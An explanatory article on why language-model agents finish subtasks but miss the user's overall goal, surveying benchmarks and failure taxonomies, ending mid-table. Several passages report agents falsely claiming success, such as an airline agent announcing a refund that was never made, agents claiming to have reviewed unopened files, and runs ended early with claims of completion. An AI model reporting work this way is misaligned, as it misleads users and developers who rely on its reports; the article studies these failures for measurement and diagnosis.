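# How language-model agents finish subtasks but miss the overall goal

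## What does it mean to finish the subtasks but miss the goal?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results in a loop. People now give these agents whole jobs, such as repairing software, processing refunds, reconciling invoices, and arranging travel. An agent often completes many of the steps, sometimes all of them, and still fails to deliver what the user asked for. This failure is harder to catch than a crash because each step can look fine on its own.

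### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs tools (a web search, a file editor, a payment system) and some memory that lasts from one call to the next. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement as a loop of prompt, model call, action and result. To find a hotel, for example, the model writes a request to a hotel-search tool. Software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads on its next turn. The model then picks a hotel and requests its price.

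That surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses for programming. Writers still disagree about where a harness begins and ends, but *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the parts that matter for missed goals: the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, when to check the work and when the run may stop. So some of an agent's mistakes may come from the harness rather than the model. For example, if the harness trims an early message to save space, and that message contained a requirement, the model may never receive the requirement again.

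The stopping rule deserves a closer look. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, each reply from the model leads either to a tool call, which keeps the loop going, or to a final delivery, which ends it. The run is over when the model opts to deliver, whether or not the job is finished. A harness can add a test at that point. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* includes a script that runs the software's test suite whenever the model tries to end its turn, and sends it back to work if the tests fail. (The script gives way on the second try, to avoid an endless loop.)

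Every run leaves a trace, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. The last message in the trace may not match the state of the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A verifier judges whether a result meets its requirement. It can be a program that queries the database, a second language model that reads the trace, or a person. Programs are fast and repeatable but tend to reject valid results in an unexpected form. Models can handle free text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibrating against human ones. People are slow and expensive.

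### Why agents split tasks up

The parent goal is the whole outcome the user asked for, including any constraints. A subtask is a part of the work with its own completion condition, and a subgoal is the subtask's intended result. For example, "Book a hotel for at most €3,200" is a subtask, and its subgoal is a hotel booked at or below that price.

Long jobs are split largely because they overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Even before the window is full, a model recalls information less accurately as it fills up, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Newer models still have this problem. In *SkillHorizon*, a benchmark of simulated business workflows, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) found that agents were less likely to pass a check at the first attempt when the earlier outputs they needed had dropped out of the window.

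One remedy is to give part of the work to a subagent, a separate agent with its own fresh context window. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) to explore a question, then return a summary of one or two thousand tokens for the lead agent to work from. Subagents can also specialise, with different instructions, tools and permissions. For example, one may be allowed only to read files while another can change them.

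Agents can also work in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a test in which agents had to name the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. A lead agent that divided the companies among subagents found the answers, while a single agent searching one step at a time did not. The test used models from mid-2025, but several agents working at once can still cover more companies than one agent can in the same time.

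Splitting a task does not require several agents. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had one agent turn a product specification into a task list, which a coding agent then worked through one feature at a time. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that splits an everyday request into an ordered list of up to six subtasks, so that the model has a shorter objective at each step.

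When a task is divided, an agent carrying out a subtask may see only part of the request. In the 2025 research system, the lead agent at first wrote instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic now advises against using subagents where steps depend on one another, because subagents report back to the main conversation and cannot communicate with each other. Zheng and colleagues note that completing every subtask does not guarantee that the product satisfies the original request, so their harness keeps that request and compares the finished product with it.

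### The Lisbon offsite

A user asks an agent to book a three-day offsite in Lisbon for 12 people, with a total budget of €9,000. Guests must be able to reach every room without climbing stairs. The agent must confirm everything and inform the finance department by Friday.

The agent splits the bookings into three subtasks, gives each a cap, and stays under every cap.

| Subtask | Cap | Spent |
|---|---|---|
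| Flights | €5,000 | €4,800 |
| Hotel | €3,200 | €3,100 |
| Meeting room | €1,500 | €1,400 |
| Total | €9,700 | €9,300 |

The user's limit was €9,000, so the trip is €300 over budget. A verifier that checked each booking separately would pass all three.

The plan was flawed before the agent spent anything. The caps add up to €9,700, so the agent could respect every one of them and still exceed the limit by as much as €700. If flights had cost €4,400, the same plan would have produced a trip for €8,900 and nobody would have noticed the flaw, so a good result is weak evidence that the plan was sound.

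Suppose the caps had been €4,600, €3,000 and €1,400, which add up to exactly €9,000. At the prices the agent found, the flight and hotel subtasks would have visibly failed, and the agent would have had to look for something cheaper or go back to the user. Lisbon would have been just as expensive, but the problem would have appeared while there was still time to do something about it.

An entailment check tests whether the subgoals, together with stated facts about the domain, logically guarantee the parent goal. Applying it to the original caps before any booking would show that three amounts could each stay within their caps and still total more than €9,000.

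The Lisbon trip is invented, but researchers have documented similar failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and repeatedly found plans that satisfied constraints individually but not together. Its starkest example is TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of multi-day itineraries, where GPT-4 satisfied single constraints far more often than it produced a plan that satisfied all of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, but shared budgets still cause trouble in 2026 tests because money spent on one subtask is unavailable for the others.

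### Four ways for the trip to go wrong

Suppose this time the bookings cost €8,900 and every room is step-free, but nobody informs finance because the plan contained no subtask for it. This is a decomposition gap, a part of the parent goal that no subtask or combination of subtasks guarantees. The €300 overrun also comes from a decomposition gap, but that one is harder to spot because all three subtasks mention money, so the limit seems to be covered.

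In another version, the agent reads the step-free requirement, copies it into its notes, and then spends a long time comparing flights. When it later chooses a hotel, it no longer takes the requirement into account, and some of the rooms are up a flight of stairs. A lost constraint is a requirement that the agent was given but stops acting on. Zheng and colleagues describe an office example, in which an agent researches a topic on the web and no longer follows an early formatting instruction by the time it edits the document. Lost constraints can overlap with decomposition gaps. If a lead agent leaves "step-free" out of its instructions to a hotel subagent, the plan has a gap and the constraint is lost.

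Suppose the hotel puts the rooms on hold, pending confirmation, and the agent reports that the trip is booked and ends the run. This is premature termination, which means ending the run by choice, usually with a claim of success, before meeting the parent goal. Crashes and runs that exhaust their time or budget don't count. An approaching limit can still play a part, though. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, would wrap up tasks too soon as it neared the end of its context window.

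Interpretation drift is a change during the work in what the agent takes the task to be. Suppose the agent finds that prices in Lisbon are high. After many searches for lower ones, it comes to treat the task as "find the cheapest beds in Lisbon" and books a hostel dormitory far under budget, with nowhere for 12 people to hold a meeting. This differs from a lost constraint, where the agent drops one requirement but is still arranging an offsite. After interpretation drift, the agent is working on a different task, though it may do every later step competently.

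### Three situations that look alike

People say that an agent "did the steps but missed the goal" about three different situations. The user may not be able to tell them apart, because in each one the agent has stopped, its message sounds as if the work is finished, and the offsite is not what the user asked for.

In one situation, the agent actually completes every subtask but still misses the goal. The €9,300 trip is an example. All three bookings exist, each within its cap, and repeating any of the subtasks more carefully would change nothing. This situation is easy to overlook because parent goals can also contain conditions that must hold along the way. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the procedures of a payments company, gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. If an agent pays a $60 retainer, the payment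 tool accepts the transaction, but the account has breached its reserve, even if later refunds bring the closing balance back up. The benchmark therefore checks separately whether the agent reached the requested outcome, followed the rules on the way there, and left alone what it was not supposed to touch.

In a different situation, the agent does most of the subtasks and abandons the rest. It books the flights and the hotel but never gets to the meeting room, though its plan may have been perfect. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu and colleagues count hundreds of runs that met at least three-quarters of their local goals (the benchmark's term for the requirements of the separate pieces of work) and left others undone. They score local goals separately from success on the whole task, which is better than a single pass mark, but the two scores alone do not show which situation a run was in. A high average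 on local goals with a low success rate could come from abandoned work or from finished pieces that do not fit together. In the benchmark's social-media workflows, agents ran a supplied script correctly and submitted exactly what it had computed, but the next stage of the business process rejected the submission, mostly because of requirements about earlier sources or current audience loads.

In the remaining case, the agent reports subtasks as done that it did not do. For example, the hotel subagent writes "12 rooms confirmed" when the hotel has no reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch false success. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database has no record of either. *MCAIR* (2026) turns the idea into two yes-or-no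 judgements: whether the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and whether the final report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful when the first answer is no and the second is yes.

An agent can make a real change and still report a result that the change didn't achieve. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a user whose program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and said that they would now exist in time. But the code discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

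The definitions from Advani and *MCAIR* apply to the task as a whole, and at that level a false claim can accompany any of the three situations. For example, an agent planning an offsite can complete every subtask, spend €9,300, and falsely report that the total is within budget. Classifying a run correctly therefore requires checking both the trace and the actual state of the world to see whether the agent did each subtask, left it undone, or only claimed to have done it. The agent's closing message is not enough evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents agents that claimed to have reviewed a whole set of files when they had never opened some of them. Yet, as Yang and colleagues point out, developers rarely follow each action, so they often rely mainly on the agent's report to know what it did.

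Identifying what went wrong depends as much on what counts as finishing the subtask as on the evidence. For example, the hotel rooms may be on hold but unconfirmed when Friday ends. If the subtask was "put 12 rooms on hold", the agent completed it and the plan was too weak. If the subtask was "confirm 12 rooms" and the agent stopped before confirming them, it abandoned the work. If the agent reported a confirmation that the hotel never gave, the report was false.

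## How often is most of the work done while the whole task fails?

Agents often do most of a long task but fail the whole, although the rate depends on how long the task is and on who decides what counts as a part. Most benchmarks can't measure this because they record only a pass or a fail for each run. Several benchmarks from 2026 score the parts and the whole separately, as TravelPlanner did in 2024, and the two scores can differ widely. On the longest finance tasks in one of the 2026 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got an average of 85.8% of the parts right but completed none of the tasks.

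### Seven simulated businesses

That result comes from *SkillHorizon*, a benchmark of business workflows that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. Its seven settings are finance, equipment maintenance, social-media campaigns, travel and freight, research reviews, document management and manufacturing. A program builds each task by linking pieces of work so that later pieces need the outputs of earlier ones. In a finance task, the agent processes dozens or hundreds of packages of source data, closes the accounts one stage at a time, and publishes a release that depends on every closure. A scripted solver must complete each task with the agent's tools before the task enters the benchmark, so every task is possible.

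Liu and colleagues also use the scripted solution to measure each task's size. They count the tokens in the solution's tool calls and their results, then sort the tasks into five bands, from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (up to about a million). Each band has 210 tasks. Five models attempted all 1,050 tasks, for 5,250 runs.

Each run gets two scores. Local-goal completion is the share of the task's local goals that hold when the run ends. Depending on the setting, a local goal might be a finance package, a repaired device or a published page. Goals in stages the agent never reached count as unmet. Task success requires every local goal plus some conditions on the whole job, such as acceptance of the repaired system. A run that meets 18 of 20 local goals scores 90% on local-goal completion and zero on task success.

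| Model | Local goals met, 64K | Task success, 64K | Local goals met, 1M | Task success, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 90.0% | 73.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 82.9% | 48.9% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 78.6% | 21.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 51.4% | 34.1% | 1.9% |
| Mean | 90.4% | 75.5% | 46.8% | 22.3% |

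Liu and colleagues count 656 runs that met at least three-quarters of their local goals but not all of them. That is one in eight of all runs, and a little under a quarter of the 2,826 that failed. Failing with most of the work done is therefore common, but it isn't the usual way to fail. At 1M, 47.1% of all runs met fewer than a quarter of their local goals.

Two models had zero task success at 1M, but one of them still did most of the work. On maintenance tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash restored 98.6% of the devices at 64K but only 4.6% at 1M. On finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 85.8% of packages right at 1M, down from 93.7%, while its task success fell from 66.7% to zero. The finance tasks at 1M have between 480 and 1,152 packages, so even in the smallest, a 14% shortfall would leave about 68 packages missing or wrong.

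Liu and colleagues also look only at runs that met at least 80% of their local goals. Task success among these runs falls from 92.1% at 64K to 65.7% at 1M. Part of the drop comes from the cut-off itself, though fitting the pieces together may well get harder as tasks grow. A research task at 64K has three review rounds, so a run must finish all three to reach 80%. At 1M there are five or six rounds, so a run can miss one and still qualify. Document tasks grow from at most 10 pages to as many as 105, so a qualifying run can be missing two pages of a 10-page document or about 20 of a 105-page one. The mix of models and settings among qualifying runs also changes.

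### When every local goal was met

In *SkillHorizon*, only 11 of the 2,435 runs that met all their local goals failed the overall task. Two were finance runs at 64K, and nine were maintenance runs at 1M.

Only 53 maintenance runs at 1M restored every device, and those nine, or 17% of them, still failed. A run can fail after every device is repaired because the task also requires the agent to restore the services that depend on the devices, account for the resources it used, and get the whole system accepted.

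Other runs failed narrowly. In a family of finance tasks about maintaining published releases, Qwen3.8-Flash met 99.9% of the local goals on average but succeeded on only 39 of 50 tasks. The failed runs must therefore have missed, on average, less than 1% of their local goals.

Agents met every local goal but failed the whole task in 11 of 5,250 runs, a count that depends on how Liu and colleagues defined a local goal. A finance package counts as complete only when its outputs are current and the agent has used them to close a stage. A page counts only when the agent has published the current version and updated the tracker to match. The local goals therefore already include much of the work of combining the parts. In the social-media tasks, a local goal is unmet if the next stage rejects correct script outputs, so those runs are not among the 11.

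The €9,300 Lisbon trip counts as "every part done" only because its hotel subtask was "book within €3,200". If the subtask had been "book at a price that keeps the trip within €9,000", the same run would count as having a part missing.

### Terminal and desktop work

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal, generally with a limit of 90 minutes. The tasks include repairing a broken climate-data program, reproducing a published experiment and playing Super Mario Bros. At the end of a run, a grader gives each subtask a score *r* between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

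R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The weights *w* are equal by default, but the designers gave the final goal more weight where they thought it necessary. A run passes if R is at least 0.95.

Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 earned partial credit, including 90 near-misses that scored at least 0.75 but fell short of the pass mark. There were therefore nearly two near-misses for every pass. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had no passes but five near-misses, one scoring 0.94. As in *SkillHorizon*, though, most failed runs were far from passing. Near-misses make up 12% of the runs that didn't pass, and most of the unresolved runs were still in progress when time ran out.

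*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the benchmark, covers newer models, extends the time limit to three hours, adds 31 tasks, and fixes defects in the tasks and the grading software. Some of those defects stopped certain tasks from producing any reward, so a few low scores in the original may be artefacts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first among 15 models, with a mean reward of 0.69, and solved 37 of 77 tasks at the 0.95 threshold.

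Astra's lead came from 30 new tasks in which the agent sees examples of how a scientific or engineering program behaves and has to rebuild it. Astra solved 24 of those, with a mean reward of 0.93. On the other 47 tasks, nearly all carried over from the original benchmark, it solved 13 and averaged 0.54. Grok 4.5, the best model in the first round, had solved 13 of the original 46 and averaged 0.51. The time limits differ and some tasks changed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little sign that newer models have closed the gap between partial and full completion on the older tasks.

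Of the 77 tasks, 24 went unsolved by every model, and on nine of those 24 no model scored above 0.2. The unfinished tasks were therefore not mostly one step from completion. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is sustained debugging and repair.

Desktop work shows a similar gap. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must work out the right amount from messy receipts, find supporting records in email and on banking sites, and respond to a new message that changes the task partway through. The benchmark runs an average of 27 checks per task on the computer's final state. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest workflows,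 full completion dropped towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

### How much of the gap is compounding?

Some gap between the subtask and whole-task success rates is unavoidable, even when an agent has a sound plan and forgets no instructions, because a single failed subtask can fail the whole task. If a task has 20 subtasks and an agent has a 98% chance of completing each, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 95% per subtask, the chance falls to 36%.

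The share of runs that succeed depends heavily on whether the agent misses subtasks independently. An agent that completes 98% of its 20 subtasks on average misses 0.4 per run. If no run has more than one miss, 40% of runs fail and 60% succeed. If all the misses fall in the same 2% of runs, with every subtask in those runs missed, 98% succeed. Independent misses give a success rate near the bottom of this range.

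The desktop benchmark *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 computer tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, with each subgoal depending on those before it. It reports the share of subgoals that each model met, leaving out impossible ones, and the share of tasks in which the model met all of them. For a rough comparison, the last column of the table below estimates the share of tasks each model would complete if every task had nine subgoals and they failed independently.

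| Model | Subgoals met | Tasks with every subgoal met | Same, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9% | 59.0% | 3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 52.5% | 28.9% | 0.3% |

If subgoals failed independently, far more tasks would fail than actually do. Some tasks have fewer than nine steps once impossible subgoals are left out, which would raise the predicted success rates, but they would match Gemini's results only if its tasks averaged fewer than two subgoals. In *SkillHorizon*'s document tasks at 1M, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 97.2% of the pages. With 52 to 105 pages per task, independence would give a success rate between about 5% and 23%, but the actual rate was 66.7%. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 completed one in five tasks, though it would have had less than one chance in ten million of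 completing a task if the 27 checkpoints were independent and equally weighted.

So failures cluster, and an agent tends to get everything right on some tasks and a great deal wrong on others. This is partly because tasks differ in difficulty and partly because a failed step can cause the steps that need its output to fail. If an agent faces nine equally hard subgoals per task, never gets past the first one it fails, and finishes 75.7% of its tasks, as Opus 5 did, it should meet about 86% of its subgoals overall. Opus 5 met 85.6%. For MiniMax M3, the same calculation gives 53%, and the actual figure was 52.5%.

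The chain fits the other two models in the table less well. Gemini met fewer subgoals than the chain predicts (67.9% against 75%). GPT-5.6 Sol met more (93.1% against 85%), which suggests that it often missed a subgoal but still completed later ones. Even where the predictions match the results, they don't prove that early failures blocked later subgoals, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce similar figures.

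Compounding also doesn't explain why agents do worse on the individual goals in longer tasks. If an agent's chance of meeting each local goal stayed the same regardless of task length, adding goals would reduce task success but not the average share of goals met. In *SkillHorizon* that share fell by nearly half, from 90.4% to 46.8%. Some of the fall comes from agents ending their runs early, with much of their tool-call allowance unused. Later goals also depend on earlier results, and a long task gives an agent more of those results to keep track of. Liu and colleagues add both work and connections as tasks grow, so their results don't separate the effect of length from that of dependence.

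A modest gap, such as 95% success on the parts and 75% on the whole, therefore needs no special explanation. Multiplying the parts' success rates would produce a larger gap on any task with more than five parts. But multiplication doesn't explain why a particular part failed, or why a run failed when every part succeeded. Explaining the second kind of failure requires looking at what the parts were supposed to guarantee.

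### What the scores depend on

In all of these benchmarks, the designers divide each task into parts, and the agent may never have planned around those parts. A score of 60% could come from a plan that left things out or from a perfect plan abandoned partway through, so the scores can't show whether the agent's plan was good.

Partial credit also depends on the subtasks' weights. A run that completes four of five equally weighted subtasks scores 0.8, which counts as a near-miss in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. If the missed subtask weighs as much as the other four together, the same run scores 0.5 and doesn't count as one. The choice of scoring method can matter even more. On the 30 rebuilding tasks in the second version, Li and colleagues report an average of 0.221 with a pass-or-fail verifier and 0.653 with one that awards credit for six stages of progress.

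*OSWorld-Pro* has a further source of error because a language model judges whether the agent met each subgoal. Wang and colleagues find that the judge agrees with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. But judging errors also compound, and if they were independent, the judge would get all nine subgoals of a task right only 58% of the time. The figure for complete tasks is therefore less reliable than the figure for subgoals, though mistakes in opposite directions will partly cancel out.

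These benchmarks cover the newest models unevenly. GPT-6 Astra appears only in the second terminal benchmark, which tested no Claude model, and Claude Opus 5 appears only in *OSWorld-Pro*. *SkillHorizon* tested neither. Three of its five models come from their makers' lighter "Flash" lines, and it ran nearly everything at medium reasoning effort, so its averages probably understate what the strongest agents could do in late 2026.

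The harness may matter as much as the model. Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, keeping medium reasoning and the same limits on tool calls. Sol completed nine of the 50 in the benchmark's standard harness and 42 in Codex. The switch changed the tool interface, the connection to the model and the handling of long histories, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the difference. Sol's zero on the longest finance tasks, the starkest result in the benchmark, is therefore a result for Sol in the standard harness and may not hold in others.

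## What do the failure taxonomies count, and can the counts be trusted?

Benchmark scores show how often agents miss a goal, but not why. To find out why, researchers read the traces of failed runs and sort what went wrong into types. A failure taxonomy lists and defines these types, so researchers can count how often each one occurs. The taxonomies are useful, and trained annotators mostly agree on how to apply them. The counts are weaker evidence, because most are counts of labels rather than runs and they depend heavily on where the researchers looked. They also can't show how common decomposition gaps are, since neither of the two taxonomies designed for labelling agents' traces has a separate category for them.

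### From traces to categories

Annotators often begin with open coding: they read traces without a fixed list of failures and write a short note wherever something goes wrong. For the Lisbon offsite, the notes might be "hotel has stairs" and "nobody told finance". The annotators then compare notes, merge those that describe the same problem, and define each type of failure that remains. They stop when new traces no longer produce new types.

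Deciding which failure labels to merge or split takes judgement. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, but split failures that looked alike if they differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. For example, a failed tool call belongs to one type if the agent invented an argument and to another if the request was valid but the outside service was down.

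A definition is of little use if two people apply it differently, so two annotators label the same traces independently and the researchers measure their agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

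Suppose two people look for lost constraints in 200 traces. Each flags 20 traces, and 13 of them are the same. They agree on 186 of the 200, or 93%. But most traces contain no lost constraint, so chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.61. Both people flagged fewer than half of the 27 traces that at least one of them flagged. If they had both flagged 16 of the same traces, kappa would be 0.78, and with 18 it would be 0.89.

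Agreement also improves with practice. In a pilot, Li and colleagues got kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote their definitions and rules for borderline cases, two people reached between 0.61 and 0.79 in a later check, depending on what they were labelling. Some of the improvement presumably came from learning shared conventions, so a high kappa shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition identifies the real cause.

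Labelling long traces by hand is slow, so researchers usually have an LLM judge do most of it. They put the failure definitions in a prompt, compare the judge's labels with human labels on a small sample, and then run the judge on the rest.

### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to build MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They collected traces from seven multi-agent frameworks running more than 200 tasks. They developed the taxonomy by coding 150 traces by hand, and human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88. An LLM judge, which agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77, then did most of the labelling for a larger set of 1,642 traces.

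MAST has 14 types of failure, which Cemri and colleagues call modes, in three categories.

| Category | Share of labels | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Step repetition 15.7%; unaware of when to stop 12.4%; disobeyed task specification 11.8%; lost conversation history 2.8%; disobeyed role specification 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Mismatch between reasoning and action 13.2%; task derailment 7.4%; failure to ask for clarification 6.8%; conversation reset 2.2%; ignored another agent's input 1.9%; withheld information 0.8% |
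| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; premature termination 6.2% |

Six of the modes directly concern missed goals. An agent disobeys the task specification when it ignores a requirement of the task. It loses conversation history when earlier messages drop out and it carries on without them. Task derailment means wandering away from the assigned task, and premature termination means stopping before the work is done. The two verification modes cover systems that check too little and systems that check but pass a wrong result. The six account for 45.5% of the labels.

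Stopping too late seems to have been at least as much of a problem for these systems as stopping too early. The label for agents that are unaware of when to stop, and so tend to carry on needlessly, is twice as common as the label for premature termination.

The 14 shares add up to 100% even though one run can contain several failures, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. Premature termination makes up 6.2% of labels, but the share of runs that ended early may differ. If 100 runs had 500 labels between them, 31 of those labels would be premature termination, and as many as 31 runs could have ended early. If the same runs had only 100 labels, at most about six could have.

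A failure's share can also change even if the failure happens just as often. If a better harness stopped agents from repeating steps and changed nothing else, every other failure's share in the table would grow by nearly a fifth.

Cemri and colleagues also give two other splits between the three categories, 37.2/31.4/31.4 and 41.8/36.9/21.3 (in the table's order). The table's split covers all 1,642 traces. One of the others covers 210 traces, and they don't state the sample for the remaining one. System design is the largest category in all three splits, but verification ranges from about a fifth of the labels to nearly a third. The choice of traces alone could therefore produce a difference of ten percentage points between two studies.

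The counts also depend on the type of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with a taxonomy for agents that serve different people and keep their information private. This second taxonomy has no counterpart for step repetition, lost history or conversation reset, on the grounds that these failures require agents to share one process. That seems too strong, since an agent working alone can repeat a step or lose part of its history. But those three modes make up 20.7% of MAST's labels, so even a modest change in how agents share information could alter the whole distribution. Some failures in the private setting also have no MAST counterpart, because they arise only when agents have separate clients or separate information.

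### HORIZON

MAST covers teams of agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines how a single agent's failures change as its task gets longer. Its benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions. The researchers lengthen a task either by inserting steps that can't be skipped or by joining independent tasks.

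The study covers more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks in four domains: websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. The agents used GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, which date from 2025.

HORIZON has seven categories of failure, and a run can belong to more than one:

- Environment errors, such as not noticing that a page hasn't loaded.
- Instruction errors, such as missing a condition in the request.
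- False assumptions about the task or the world.
- Planning errors, which include wrong actions and wrongly ordered steps.
- History error accumulation, in which later steps build on an early mistake.
- Memory limitation, in which information has dropped out of the agent's context.
- Catastrophic forgetting, in which the information is still in the context but the agent no longer acts on it. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase means that a model loses old skills when it learns new ones.)

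Wang and colleagues drew on more than traces to derive these categories. They began with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product or process can go wrong, then refined the list using failures described in earlier papers. Two people labelled 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement between an LLM judge and one human annotator on 40 runs was 0.84.

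The paper's main claim about causes is that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Success rates fell with task length in all four domains, often sharply after a certain point. But the main chart of failure types groups runs by domain, not length, so it can't show whether the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

The totals in that chart also make it hard to call memory failures dominant overall. Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together make up 27.5%, so the two memory categories account for less than that. The other 72.5% covers planning errors, instruction errors, environment errors and history error accumulation. The totals combine tasks of every length, so memory failures could still be much more common on the longest tasks.

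Memory errors are almost certain to increase somewhat with task length because of how they are defined. An agent can't run out of context on a task that fits comfortably within it, and Wang and colleagues describe both memory categories as mostly specific to long tasks. Planning errors also occur on short tasks, so their definition doesn't imply an increase. Showing that they become dominant would require counting planning errors per run at each task length, for the same model in the same domain. A rising share of labels wouldn't be enough, for the same reason as with MAST.

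Even the sample size is unclear. The text gives 3,100 as the total number of runs, but the chart's caption gives it as the number of failed runs. If the text is right, the chart covers fewer than 3,100 failures.

The claim is still plausible, because longer tasks push more of an agent's earlier outputs out of the context window, and agents in *SkillHorizon* did worse when that happened.

### Failures that people report

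MAST and HORIZON classify runs that researchers set up. Li and colleagues instead collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub. They extracted 1,196 failure episodes from 467 reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects. They also collected 397 failure records from research papers.

Their taxonomy has 65 types of failure. Each GitHub episode also gets labels for the stage of work at which the failure arose, the ability involved (such as reasoning or taking actions), and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. According to their mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the records from papers belong to types with no counterpart in MAST.

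The 63% is a rough estimate. As a check, Li and colleagues judged 50 random episodes individually and found that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, whereas the mapping had given 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes, but chance would produce much of that agreement, so kappa is only about 0.32. Both methods still put the share of episodes MAST couldn't express well above half.

This doesn't mean that MAST overlooks most missed goals. Nearly half of the GitHub episodes (47.5%) had causes outside the agent, and failures of outside tools and services alone made up 26.3%. MAST describes agent behavior, so it mostly doesn't cover problems such as a payment service being down. Every MAST mode does correspond to at least one of the 65 types.

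The measured share of planning failures depends heavily on where researchers look. Planning failures make up 8.1% of the records from papers but only 0.7% of the GitHub episodes (eight cases). Li and colleagues found the GitHub reports by searching for words such as "error", "timeout" and "crash", which can miss planning failures. If an offsite goes €300 over budget, for example, the user may notice the overrun without realising that the plan allowed it, and may never file a report. Papers are skewed the other way, because researchers often build tests specifically to find planning failures. The gap therefore doesn't establish that bad plans are mainly a problem in benchmarks.

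Li and colleagues warn against reading either set of shares as the frequency of failures in real use. They found that the contrast between papers and GitHub persists when they reweight the projects or drop the ten largest, but these checks can't distinguish a rare failure from one that people rarely report.

The same limit applies to the Oxford review by Albayaydh and colleagues. Its 27 papers are good evidence that conflicts between constraints aren't limited to one benchmark, but they don't show how often these conflicts occur in ordinary work. Some of the papers may well be sources for the literature records that Li and colleagues counted.

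### Where the four patterns fall

None of these taxonomies was designed around decomposition gaps, lost constraints, premature termination and interpretation drift. The table gives the nearest match for each.

| Pattern | Cemri and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition gap | No category of its own; may appear as disobeyed task specification or missing verification | No category of its own; falls within planning errors | Nearest match is planning failure |
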